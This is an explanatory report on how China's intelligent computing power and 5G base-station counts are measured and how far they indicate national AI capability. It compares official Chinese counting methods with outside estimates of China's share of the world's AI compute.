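# China's AI computing power and 5G build-out as indicators of national AI capability

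## What computing power and 5G figures are meant to show

Governments, forecasters and journalists cite China's total computing power and its number of 5G base stations as signs of the country's strength in artificial intelligence (AI). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecommunications and much of Chinese industry, publishes both figures. At the end of June 2026, China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing power", the official category for computing capacity built for AI, according to *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua. At the end of August, it had 5.195 million 5G base stations, the radio equipment that links phones and other devices to the network. These made up 39.7% of the country's mobile base stations, according to 周's *截至8月末我国5G基站总数超519万个* (2026).

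Both numbers have risen since, computing power much faster. Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026) gives 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September, up 146% in a year, and 5.254 million base stations, up about 1% in a month. Officials tied only the computing figure directly to AI. Xie Cun, who heads MIIT's information and communications bureau, told the same press conference that the computing capacity strongly supports the rapid growth of China's AI industry, according to 周 and 赵 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. For 5G, the ministry said the technology had reached all 97 major categories of the national economy.

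Computing power and 5G figures can serve at most as indicators of national AI capability, which is hard to measure directly. Hospital beds are a similar indicator of a country's medical care. Beds are easier to count than care is to measure, and the two usually go together, but a ministry can buy beds without hiring nurses, and care can improve while the number of beds stays flat. An indicator's usefulness depends on how closely it is linked to what it stands for, and the links to AI capability are quite different for computing power and 5G.

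### Operations, precision and one chip

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, works by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. Each multiplication or addition of numbers with a decimal point is one floating-point operation, and FLOPS is the number of these a machine performs per second. One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18) operations per second, according to Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023). Some Chinese reports instead use the petaFLOPS (PFLOPS), which is a thousand times smaller. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives a figure of 1.59 million PFLOPS for the end of 2025, which equals 1,590 EFLOPS.

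An AI chip is a processor designed to do many of these operations at once. How many it can do depends on the precision of the numbers. In the FP64 format, each number takes up 64 bits, enough for about 16 significant decimal digits. In FP16, each takes up 16 bits, enough for about three. Shorter numbers need less memory and circuitry, so the same chip can process more of them in the same time. Physical simulations often need FP64 because rounding errors build up from step to step, but neural networks mostly work with shorter formats.

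The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that researchers often use as a yardstick, shows how much this matters. These are the maximum speeds that NVIDIA lists for its standard server version, in teraFLOPS (10^12 operations per second):

| Number format | Rated speed of one H100 |
|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 |
| FP64, on tensor cores | 67 |
| FP32 | 67 |
| FP16, on tensor cores | 1,979 |
| FP8, on tensor cores | 3,958 |

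Shorter numbers account for only part of the jump. Tensor cores, which are circuits dedicated to multiplying grids of numbers, double the FP64 rating on their own. The FP16 and FP8 ratings also rely on "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip half the numbers in a grid when those are zero. Without it, both ratings halve, which leaves FP16 at about 990.

A million teraFLOPS is one EFLOPS, so a country with a million of these chips could report 34, 1,979 or 3,958 EFLOPS, depending on the precision used. An EFLOPS figure given without its precision could therefore be off by a factor of more than a hundred. Xinhua's English bulletin did not state the precision of the 2,185 EFLOPS figure. A fuller Chinese report from Xinhua (2026) gave it as FP16 and said the total was 177% higher than a year before. That growth rate compares two totals at the same precision, since the China Academy of Information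 and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, put the June 2025 total at 788 EFLOPS, also at FP16, in its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025).

Even with the label, 2,185 EFLOPS at FP16 would correspond to about 1.1 million H100s if the total assumes sparsity and about 2.2 million if it does not. "Computing power" without the word "intelligent" is a wider category that mixes formats. Shenzhen's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, the city's plan for its computing infrastructure, set targets of 14 EFLOPS of general computing at FP32, 25 of intelligent computing at FP16 and 2 of supercomputing at FP64. Adding these to get 41 EFLOPS would not give a meaningful total, because each target is measured at a different precision.

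### Training and inference

AI chips are used both to train models and to run them. A model starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model examples, compares its predictions with the right answers, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over an enormous body of text or images. Running the finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed while the chips compute replies to users' questions. A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, but the cost of inference grows with every question.

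A single speed rating is not enough to tell how well a chip trains AI models or how well it runs them. NVIDIA projected that its H100 chip would be up to four times as fast as its predecessor at training GPT-3, an earlier language model, and up to 30 times as fast at running a large chatbot.

FLOPS measures speed, while a training run requires a total number of operations. If the whole 2,185 EFLOPS worked together at full rating, it would finish a run of 10^25 operations in about 76 minutes. That isn't possible in practice, because the capacity is spread across many sites and belongs to many owners, who have other work for it. The largest training runs need thousands of chips wired closely together. By mid-2026 China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026), and for training at the largest scale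 that count is arguably more informative than the national total.

A 5G base station exchanges radio signals with nearby devices and passes their data to the wired network. Countries differ in what they count as one station. 周 reported that Chinese operators had 1.311 billion 5G subscriptions by the end of August 2026, out of 1.849 billion mobile subscriptions. These figures measure access to a network, and most of its traffic has nothing to do with AI.

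### Three things people call national AI capability

People who call a country "ahead in AI" may mean any of three abilities. The first is building frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. A handful of companies with very large training clusters can give a country this ability, even if most of its citizens never use the models. The second is running AI for many users at once, which takes a great deal of inference capacity and tolerable prices, though the models may be a generation old or come from abroad. The third is spreading AI through the economy, so that factories, hospitals and offices change how they work.

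The natural measure of running AI at scale is the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that models process. Xinhua puts Chinese use at several hundred trillion tokens a day. On AI's spread through the economy, Xinhua reports that over 30% of manufacturers above the official size threshold use AI. Global Times reports 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, up 141.7% in a year. That figure partly reflects both scale and economic spread, since it includes engineers who redesign production lines with AI and teenagers who make cartoons with it. None of these figures measures how good the best Chinese model is.

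Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) draws a similar distinction, separating "frontier builders", "infrastructure builders" and users, and the company's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) introduces an index for each. The match is not exact, because Microsoft's infrastructure category covers computing, connectivity and skills, which are inputs to AI, whereas running AI for many people is a use of those inputs.

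The United States shows how widely AI infrastructure and AI use can differ. Microsoft (2026) found that it leads the world in both AI infrastructure and frontier models, but ranked 24th in the second half of 2025 in the share of working-age people who use AI, at 28.3%. In the first quarter of 2026 it rose to 21st, at 31.3%, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The United Arab Emirates came first, at 70.1%. Installed chips would have been a poor predictor of the top of that ranking. The usage measure also has limits ("No single metric is perfect", Microsoft (2026) concedes), and the number of people who use AI is a weak guide to what firms do with it. But the gap between 31% and 70% is too wide for measurement error alone to explain.

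### From chips to use

Several steps lie between a chip and a person who gets something done with AI, and capacity can go missing at each.

A company first buys AI chips and installs them in a data centre, with power, cooling and cabling. Rated compute is the combined maximum speed of everything installed. The 2,185 EFLOPS figure measures this, however MIIT calculates the total.

Usable compute is the smaller amount that a real AI workload obtains, because chips wait for data from memory or from each other, break down, and sit idle between jobs. MIIT's 71.4% utilization figure does not measure this loss. Xinhua's English bulletin calls it the "overall utilization rate" of the country's computing facilities, but CCTV News translates it as a "rack utilization rate", which is closer to the Chinese term. Racks are the cabinets that hold servers, and a full rack can contain idle chips, so multiplying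 2,185 by 0.714 does not give usable compute.

Developers then use usable compute to train models. The results also depend on data and researchers' skill, so equal computing power can produce models of different quality. Running the trained models, known as inference, also requires usable compute. The published total does not divide capacity between training and inference, so it alone cannot show whether a country is preparing to build better models or to serve existing ones to more people.

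5G is used only at the last stage, to carry questions from devices to a data centre and bring back the replies, and only for people and machines that connect by mobile network. An office worker on a fibre line can use the same model without it.

Computing power and 5G base stations are near opposite ends of the chain, with the models in between. Computing power has some bearing on all three meanings of national AI capability, because training and inference both use it. The number of base stations has no direct bearing on building frontier models, but it could matter for the spread of AI in places where poor mobile coverage keeps people from using it.

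### Why Chinese policy groups the two

Although computing power and 5G are very different, the same officials announce figures for both at the same press conferences because both are part of one building programme. In April 2020 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, defined "new infrastructure". Its first category, information infrastructure, included 5G and satellite internet together with AI, cloud computing, data centres and intelligent computing centres, according to the translation in China Energy Portal's *NDRC clarifies the scope of “New Infrastructure” for the first time* (2020).

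China Daily's *New infrastructure projects expected to boost economy* (2020) reports that officials and experts described the programme as a hedge against the economic damage of the coronavirus. AI was hardly the main motive at the time. The brokerage GF Securities forecast more than a trillion yuan of such investment that year, grouping 5G base stations and big data centres with car chargers and high-speed railways, projects linked by the state's wish to build them quickly.

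There is also a technical case for grouping computing power with 5G. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) defines computing power as a combination of computation, data storage and "network carrying capacity", on the view that a distant data centre is of little use without a fast connection. He Baohong, chief engineer at CAICT, made the same point about current policy in China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026), saying the aim is now to join separate computing centres into one national network. This argument is sensible, but it applies mostly to fibre. The 2023 plan's main network objectives concern transmission delays between data centres, optical network coverage and newer internet protocols on the main lines, and do not include the number of 5G base stations.

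Computing power and 5G are still grouped together, though the first purpose of the grouping has passed. MIIT's plan for the information and communications industry for 2026 to 2030 has 13 main indicators. *《信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划》印发* (崔, 2026) lists several: 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power by 2030, fifty 5G base stations per 10,000 people, 3.8 trillion yuan of cumulative investment in information infrastructure, and industry revenue of 4.1 trillion yuan. China Daily adds targets for research spending, gigabit broadband users and connected devices. None of the targets in either account concerns the quality of China's AI models.

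## How the Chinese government counts computing power

Two official bodies count China's computing power in different ways. CAICT adds up the chips and servers that manufacturers have shipped to the country, while MIIT adds up the computing power that data centres report. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) gives both totals for 2021, 202 EFLOPS from CAICT and 140 EFLOPS from MIIT. CAICT has explained its method in much more detail than MIIT, although news reports now use MIIT's totals.

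### Six years of shipments

The method in CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) rests on an assumption borrowed from accounting, that a server lasts six years. Everything shipped in the past six years counts as installed, and everything older counts as scrapped. For AI chips the formula is:

> Intelligent computing power = the sum, over the past six years, of (AI chips shipped in a year × average speed of an AI chip in that year)

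The formula for ordinary servers has the same form. The shipment numbers come from two market research firms, IDC and Gartner, and CAICT converts the result to FP32. CAICT still used the six-year rule in its 2024 blue book on computing power, *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）*, which estimated the world's total at 1,397 EFLOPS in 2023.

Suppose a small country buys these chips:

| Year | Chips shipped | Average speed (teraFLOPS, FP32) | Contribution (EFLOPS) |
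|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 15 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 60,000 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 200,000 | 20 | 4.0 |

At the end of year 6, the country has 7.8 EFLOPS. In year 7, the count drops the chips in the first row, whether or not they still work, and adds a new row.

The last two years account for 77% of the total, which is typical of a fast-growing market. China's real numbers followed a similar pattern. CAICT's 2022 edition, which counted AI servers instead of chips, put shipments over six years at just over 500,000, including 230,000 in 2021. The 2021 figure was 59% higher than 2020's, so about three quarters of the stock was less than two years old.

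This makes some flaws in the method less serious than they look. Companies do scrap chips before six years are up, but if the imaginary country had thrown away everything from its first three years, the true total would be only 12% lower. Recent shipments are a bigger worry, because if just a fifth of the chips from year 6 were still in boxes, the total would be about 11% too high. The formula also counts idle and busy chips equally, since it measures only what buyers own.

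CAICT's count leaves out phones, personal computers and small "edge" machines close to users. CAICT estimates that two million ordinary notebooks add up to one EFLOPS, so including 100 million of them would have added 50 EFLOPS to the 2020 total of 135. The omission is sensible for judging AI capability, because developers don't train large language models on large groups of laptops. The count also omits Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

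The conversion to FP32 is harder to assess because the formula and its footnotes give no conversion factor. An H100's FP32 rating is 67 teraFLOPS, but halving its FP16 rating, because FP32 numbers are twice as long, gives about 495. The same chip's contribution to the total could therefore differ by a factor of seven, depending on the method used.

### Three categories and a surprising share

CAICT sorts computing power by the hardware that supplies it. "Basic" computing power comes from servers with general-purpose processors, which run things like websites and payroll systems. "Intelligent" computing power comes from servers with AI chips, used for both training and inference. "Supercomputing" power comes from large scientific machines, whose capacity CAICT counts mainly from public rankings instead of shipments. MIIT's 2023 action plan uses the same three categories but calls the first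 one "general", and it defines the national total as their sum.

CAICT's figures for the first two years, in EFLOPS at FP32, were:

| Category | China 2020 | World 2020 | China 2021 | World 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 77 | 313 | 95 | 369 |
| Intelligent | 56 | 107 | 104 | 232 |
| Supercomputing | 2 | 9 | 3 | 14 |
| Total | 135 | 429 | 202 | 615 |

In its 2020 figures, CAICT gave China 52% of the world's intelligent computing power and the United States 19%. It put the United States ahead in basic computing power, by 43% to 26%, and in total computing power, by 36% to 31%.

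The claim is hard to believe, because it would mean that the United States, which has the most servers and the largest cloud companies, had little more than a third as much AI computing power as China. CAICT itself noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were together investing over $25 billion a quarter, most of it in very large data centres. The shipment data is a likely source of the error. Google, for example, equipped its data centres with AI chips that it designed itself and did not sell, and sales statistics can easily miss those.

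CAICT's next edition put China at 45% and the United States at 28% for 2021. If those shares are applied to the world totals, American capacity rose from about 20 EFLOPS to about 65 in one year, while China's rose by 85%. Some of that growth may be real, and some may come from the switch from counting chips to counting servers. China's lead changes too much between editions to support a claim that it was ahead. Officials do not make that claim today. In August 2025 Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, which oversees data policy, ranked China's intelligent computing power second in the world, according to China Daily (2025).

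Even if the 52% were right, it would describe where the chips were, regardless of who could make them. According to CAICT itself, Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market for AI server chips in 2020.

### What data centres report

MIIT's count begins with a survey. For the 2023 round, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2024) asked operators in the city to submit both stamped paper forms and electronic copies. A year later, in *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), issued on 9 January 2025, the commission told operators to register each computing centre online instead, on the national China Computing Platform, by 13 January.

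Both rounds applied to centres with more than 100 "standard racks". A standard rack is a unit of electrical capacity equal to 2.5 kilowatts, so a 40-kilowatt cabinet of AI servers counts as 16. The threshold is therefore 250 kilowatts, which excludes the server rooms of most offices and small firms. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) reports that China had 10.85 million standard racks in operation in June 2025, or about 27 gigawatts for all kinds of computing. Rack counts do not depend on numerical precision, so they are a useful check on the EFLOPS figures.

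The 2021 figures suggest that the two official counts differ mainly in how they treat AI servers. MIIT counted 19 million servers in data centres and CAICT counted about 20 million from six years of shipments, yet CAICT's total computing power was 44% higher. Ordinary servers missing from MIIT's count cannot explain much of that gap. AI servers could, because they made up about 2.5% of the machines in CAICT's count but half of the computing power. If MIIT missed some of them, or rated them at a lower speed, its total would be well below CAICT's.

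MIIT's count of intelligent computing power remained below CAICT's. MIIT reported 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, while CAICT had reported 104 EFLOPS for 2021. Combining the two into one series would wrongly suggest that China's AI capacity shrank during its biggest AI construction boom.

### From 90 to 748 EFLOPS in three months

MIIT's own series contains a much larger break. The ministry put total computing power at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power, according to China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025). For the first quarter of 2025, it put intelligent computing power alone at 748 EFLOPS, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). Taken at face value, these figures mean that intelligent computing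 power grew more than eightfold in three months. It grew by 5% over the next three months, to 788 EFLOPS.

The labels suggest that the unit changed. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) labels the total of 280 EFLOPS as FP32, and CAICT labels the 788 figure as FP16. The 748 figure has no label, but it is clearly in the same unit as the 788.

A change from FP32 to FP16 could explain an 8.3-fold increase in the total. Halving the length of the numbers suggests a factor of only two, which would turn 90 into 180, but tensor cores make an H100's FP16 rating about 15 times its FP32 rating, even without sparsity. A mixture of older and newer chips might have a ratio of about 8.3.

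Other evidence counts against a real eightfold jump. Gu reported in February 2025 that IDC and the server maker Inspur had estimated China's intelligent computing power for 2024 at 725.3 EFLOPS. That is within 4% of MIIT's figure for March, so at least one estimate was already near this level before the supposed jump. Data centres had 10.43 million standard racks in use, only 18.5% more than in 2024. CAICT puts Shanghai alone at 100 EFLOPS in July 2025, more than the old national total.

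The change of unit almost certainly explains most of the jump, and perhaps all of it. MIIT and the National Data Administration do not appear to have announced the change, and they have not published a figure for the same date in both units, which would show how much of the jump it explains. The online register opened in the same winter, so the ministry may also have begun to count sites it had previously missed. The published figures cannot be used to separate that effect from the change of precision.

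Mixing the two series produces absurd results. Comparing 788 EFLOPS with 90, for example, gives growth of 776% in half a year. People's Posts and Telecommunications News, the official newspaper of the telecommunications industry, mixed them less obviously when it wrote that the 748 EFLOPS accounted for 35% of the country's total computing power. That would put the total at about 2,140 EFLOPS, more than seven times the 280 of three months earlier. The 35% must come from the old series, in which the share had been 32% in December.

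The change of unit also affects comparisons with government targets. In 2023, MIIT planned for a total of 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with 35% of it, or 105 EFLOPS, being intelligent computing power. The figure of 788 is in the new unit, so it can't be compared directly with that target, although it is more than seven times as large. In the old unit, China was slightly ahead of schedule in 2024, when the ministry reported 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power and the plan implied 78.

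The unit could change again, because AI developers are moving to still shorter number formats. In August 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said it had tailored an FP8 format in its latest model to the next generation of domestic chips, according to the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). If officials started to report in FP8, the national total could double even if no chips were added.

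### The series since 2025

From March 2025 the official figures run as follows:

| Date | Intelligent computing power (EFLOPS) | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | MIIT |
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | National Data Administration |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT |

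The March 2026 figure comes from Zhang Yunming, a vice minister at MIIT, quoted in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The July figure comes from a weaker source, 0dev's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS* (2026), a news summary with no named author.

The two agencies' figures do not always agree. In August 2025 Liu gave 780 EFLOPS, slightly less than MIIT had given for June. The July 2026 figure of 2,450, however, is well above what MIIT's totals suggest. Xinhua reported those totals as 2,185 at the end of June and 2,592 at the end of September, and linear interpolation gives roughly 2,320 for the end of July. Month-to-month growth therefore means little when the two months' figures come from different agencies.

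The increase is also uneven. China added 40 EFLOPS in the second quarter of 2025, 802 over the next two quarters, and about 300 in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Construction sped up in late 2025, when the number of standard racks rose by 27%, to the 13.73 million that Global Times reported for the end of the year. But the tenfold jump in the quarterly rate seems too large for construction alone to explain. Existing data centres may also have joined the register during those months. If so, part of the 177% growth that officials announced for the year to June 2026 came from counting existing capacity for the first time.

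### Monitoring, and what stays undisclosed

An annual survey cannot produce a new national total every quarter, and the government has been building a system closer to continuous reporting. By August 2025, ten provincial-level platforms had connected to the China Computing Platform, according to the news site Huanqiu (2025). The technical manual for Xiamen's municipal platform, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), provides for daily reporting of a set of indicators. A national plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, sets a 2028 target for connecting "public" computing power across the country.

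In July 2026, the national monitoring and scheduling platform was still connected to only 1,450 of the 2,450 EFLOPS, or 59%, according to 0dev. The remaining 1,000 EFLOPS were presumably counted through surveys and company reports. The gap can also be wide at city level. Shanghai's scheduling platform had just over 18 EFLOPS connected in July 2025, some of it in Xinjiang and Hunan, compared with the 100 EFLOPS the city said it had.

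Even official statisticians have been vague about where the figures come from. The National Data Resource Survey Working Group's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）* drew on about 14,400 valid responses from government bodies, companies, laboratories and computing centres. One of its charts credits the total of 280 EFLOPS to the survey, but a footnote credits it to the website of a government technology conference. The report's account of its statistical method explains how the group estimated data production and storage, but not computing power.

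The announcements give a total and little else. They do not break it down by chip type, so nobody outside the government can check the average speed used to calculate it. They also do not break it down by owner, and 1,000 EFLOPS held by three companies would mean something quite different for frontier models than the same amount spread over hundreds of municipal centres. Disclosure by owner is unlikely because the rules for the National Data Administration's survey, *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), cite an article of the Statistics Law that forbids anyone to release data that could identify a respondent. That article would not prevent a national breakdown by chip type.

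The total must include many foreign chips. CAICT, citing IDC, reports that Chinese buyers bought more than 2.7 million AI chips in 2024 and that domestic makers supplied about 820,000 of them, or 30%. The domestic share was 15% in 2023. Most of the chips running in 2025 were therefore foreign designs, though the mix of new purchases may have changed since.

American export controls, which forbid the sale of advanced chips to China or require a licence for it, have led to chip smuggling. Neither counting method explicitly accounts for smuggled chips. CAICT's formula includes them only if IDC and Gartner detect the sales, and MIIT's register includes them only if the operator reports them. An operator that fears losing its suppliers has a reason not to. The official total could therefore be too low by an amount that the ministry itself may not know.

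## How outside researchers estimate each country's AI compute

Researchers outside the Chinese government cannot survey China's data centres, so they estimate the country's AI compute from announcements of large computer clusters, chip makers' accounts, customs records, and the amount of computing that known AI services must need. Their estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 15%, mostly because they differ in what they count and the date they cover.

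### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is a poor measure of computing power. *AI Chip Owners*, a data explorer from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated speed of one Nvidia H100 on 8-bit numbers without sparsity, or 1,979 trillion operations per second.

Take Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese AI chip. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, found 16-bit ratings of 780 to 800 trillion operations per second. They found no published 8-bit rating, so they assumed that the chip runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. With the lower rating, the conversion is:

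> 780 × 2 = 1,560 trillion operations per second at 8 bits
>
> 1,560 ÷ 1,979 = 0.79 H100e

A hundred thousand 910C chips count as 79,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). This figure uses the chip's 8-bit rating, which is double its 16-bit rating. For chips that can't calculate with 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rating, and under that rule a 910C would count as only 0.39 H100e.

The same calculation gives about 2.5 H100e for Nvidia's newer B200 and 0.15 for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed but gave it very fast access to memory, which matters more for inference, so the 0.15 figure understates how well the chip runs models. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, describes the H20 as arguably more powerful than the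 H100 for this purpose. H100e totals are better suited to comparing capacity for training.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* begins to address this with an index for inference that includes memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The national estimates below all use H100e or plain operations per second, so they could rank countries wrongly for inference.

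### Counting known clusters

The most direct method is to list the large AI clusters, which are groups of AI chips on a single campus. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched for them in company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of AI training runs. They included a cluster if it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it opened. In March 2025 the leading system was Colossus, a 200,000-chip cluster owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, so a new cluster needed roughly 2,000 chips of the same kind to qualify.

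The researchers multiplied the number of chips in each of 470 clusters by the chips' rated speed, then added up the results by country. The United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, gave the same shares for May 2025.

The list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues believe the shares are still broadly representative, but this is true only if the list covers a similar fraction of each country's capacity. If they had found Chinese clusters only half as often as others, China's true share would be 26% instead of 15%. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese entries as lower bounds because little information about Chinese computing infrastructure is public.

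The list also has a large gap on the American side. Google rarely publicises where it installs its own AI chips, called TPUs, so Pilz and colleagues found few of them. Epoch AI later estimated that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, most of it in TPUs. The two gaps skew the estimate of China's share in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the list alone which gap is larger.

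Users of the public dataset also have to filter it, because it includes clusters that don't exist yet. A campus planned in Abu Dhabi for 2030 is listed at 20 million H100e, about as much as the entire world had at the end of 2025.

Cluster data remain the best source on the size of individual machines, which national totals don't show. For example, they show that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

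### From sales to owners

Chip makers publish their revenue, so researchers can estimate the number of chips sold by dividing revenue by price. In one such estimate, You et al. start with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI hardware, split it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divide each part by an average price from press and analyst reports.

For example, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts Chinese purchases of the H20 at almost $18 billion. At a price of about $12,000 each, that is about 1.5 million chips, or 225,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at 0.15 H100e per chip.

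Nvidia later provided a check on the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company's sales outside China had reached 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next. The model by You and colleagues had produced estimates of 4.3 million and 2.5 million, and these errors of 8% and 15% are small for this subject.

Researchers have no such check for Huawei. Estimates of its 2025 output of Ascend chips ranged from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). You et al. settled on about 800,000 because SemiAnalysis's estimate was far more detailed than the others. They estimate Huawei's total for 2024 and 2025 at about 710,000 H100e.

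Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners. It assigns China nearly all the models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and 10% to 20% of the A100s (the H100's predecessor) that Nvidia sold before the first controls in October 2022. Its median estimate for China's legally bought Nvidia chips is 400,000 H100e. Including Huawei's output and a few chips from the American company AMD, Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, had over 70%.

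The 5% figure is close to a minimum. It leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also leaves out every Chinese chip designer except Huawei, since the sales data cover only Amazon, AMD, Google, Huawei and Nvidia. A smaller error runs in the other direction, because You and colleagues do not subtract chips that have broken down or been retired. CAICT's six-year rule does remove the oldest chips.

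### From customs records to countries

Sales data show who bought a chip but often not where it went. Customs records can show where, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Epoch AI used these records to follow chips across borders and added an estimate of China's own production, which foreign customs records don't cover. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

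*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a press account of the same research, reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by count. The average chip there therefore has only about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. The article also reports that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, more than its share of the total since 2022. It wrongly places Epoch AI at the University of Washington.

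The accuracy of customs records depends on the declarations behind them. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, but so could differences in how the two countries classify goods, or a stopover recorded as the destination. Whatever the cause, an analyst who relied on Malaysia's records would estimate far less hardware in China than one who relied on China's.

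For Chinese-made chips, this method depends on the same kind of production estimates as the sales method, so if Huawei made only 200,000 chips in 2025, both methods' estimates are too high.

### ChinaTalk's count of Chinese compute

The estimates so far leave out at least one source of Chinese compute. ChinaTalk tried to include all of them, wherever the chips were and however Chinese companies got access to them:

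| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips, bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Foreign chips, smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total looks too wide. Its lower end is the sum of the four lower ends, and its upper end is the sum of the four upper ends. That would be right only if all four estimates were too high together or too low together, but an error in estimating Huawei's output has little to do with an error in estimating smuggling. If the four errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a range of about 2.2 to 4 million.

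Legal purchases are the firmest part, because the sellers are public companies. ChinaTalk took most of the numbers from Epoch AI:

| Chip | Number bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 36,000 | 22,000 |

Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips, in China until new controls stopped it in October 2023. Three quarters of the chips in the table are H20s, but they account for less than half of the H100e. A measure better suited to inference would make China's legal purchases look considerably larger.

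Of the 904,000 H100e made in China, Huawei accounts for about 701,000, from 600,000 of its older 910B chips and 650,000 of the 910C. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head accounts for 70,500, Cambricon for about 44,000, Hygon for 27,000 and Baidu's Kunlunxin for 26,000. Some of the smaller companies' numbers date from mid-2025, so they may understate those companies' share. But ChinaTalk calls it an open question whether Huawei's chips and software perform as specified.

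### How much compute smugglers brought in

Smuggled chips are harder to count, and a single news story can change an estimate substantially. For 2024, ChinaTalk used the median estimate of 140,000 chips from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. It counted each chip as one H100e. For 2025, it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew a random value for each uncertain input and calculated the total, repeating this 200,000 times. The median was 240,000 H100e. After American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, ChinaTalk raised its median by 30%, to 312,000.

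Epoch AI's estimate was higher, with a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It blended two estimates. One started from chips that prosecutors and journalists said had left legitimate supply chains, and had a median of 530,000. The other started from reports on the resale market inside China and had a median of 700,000.

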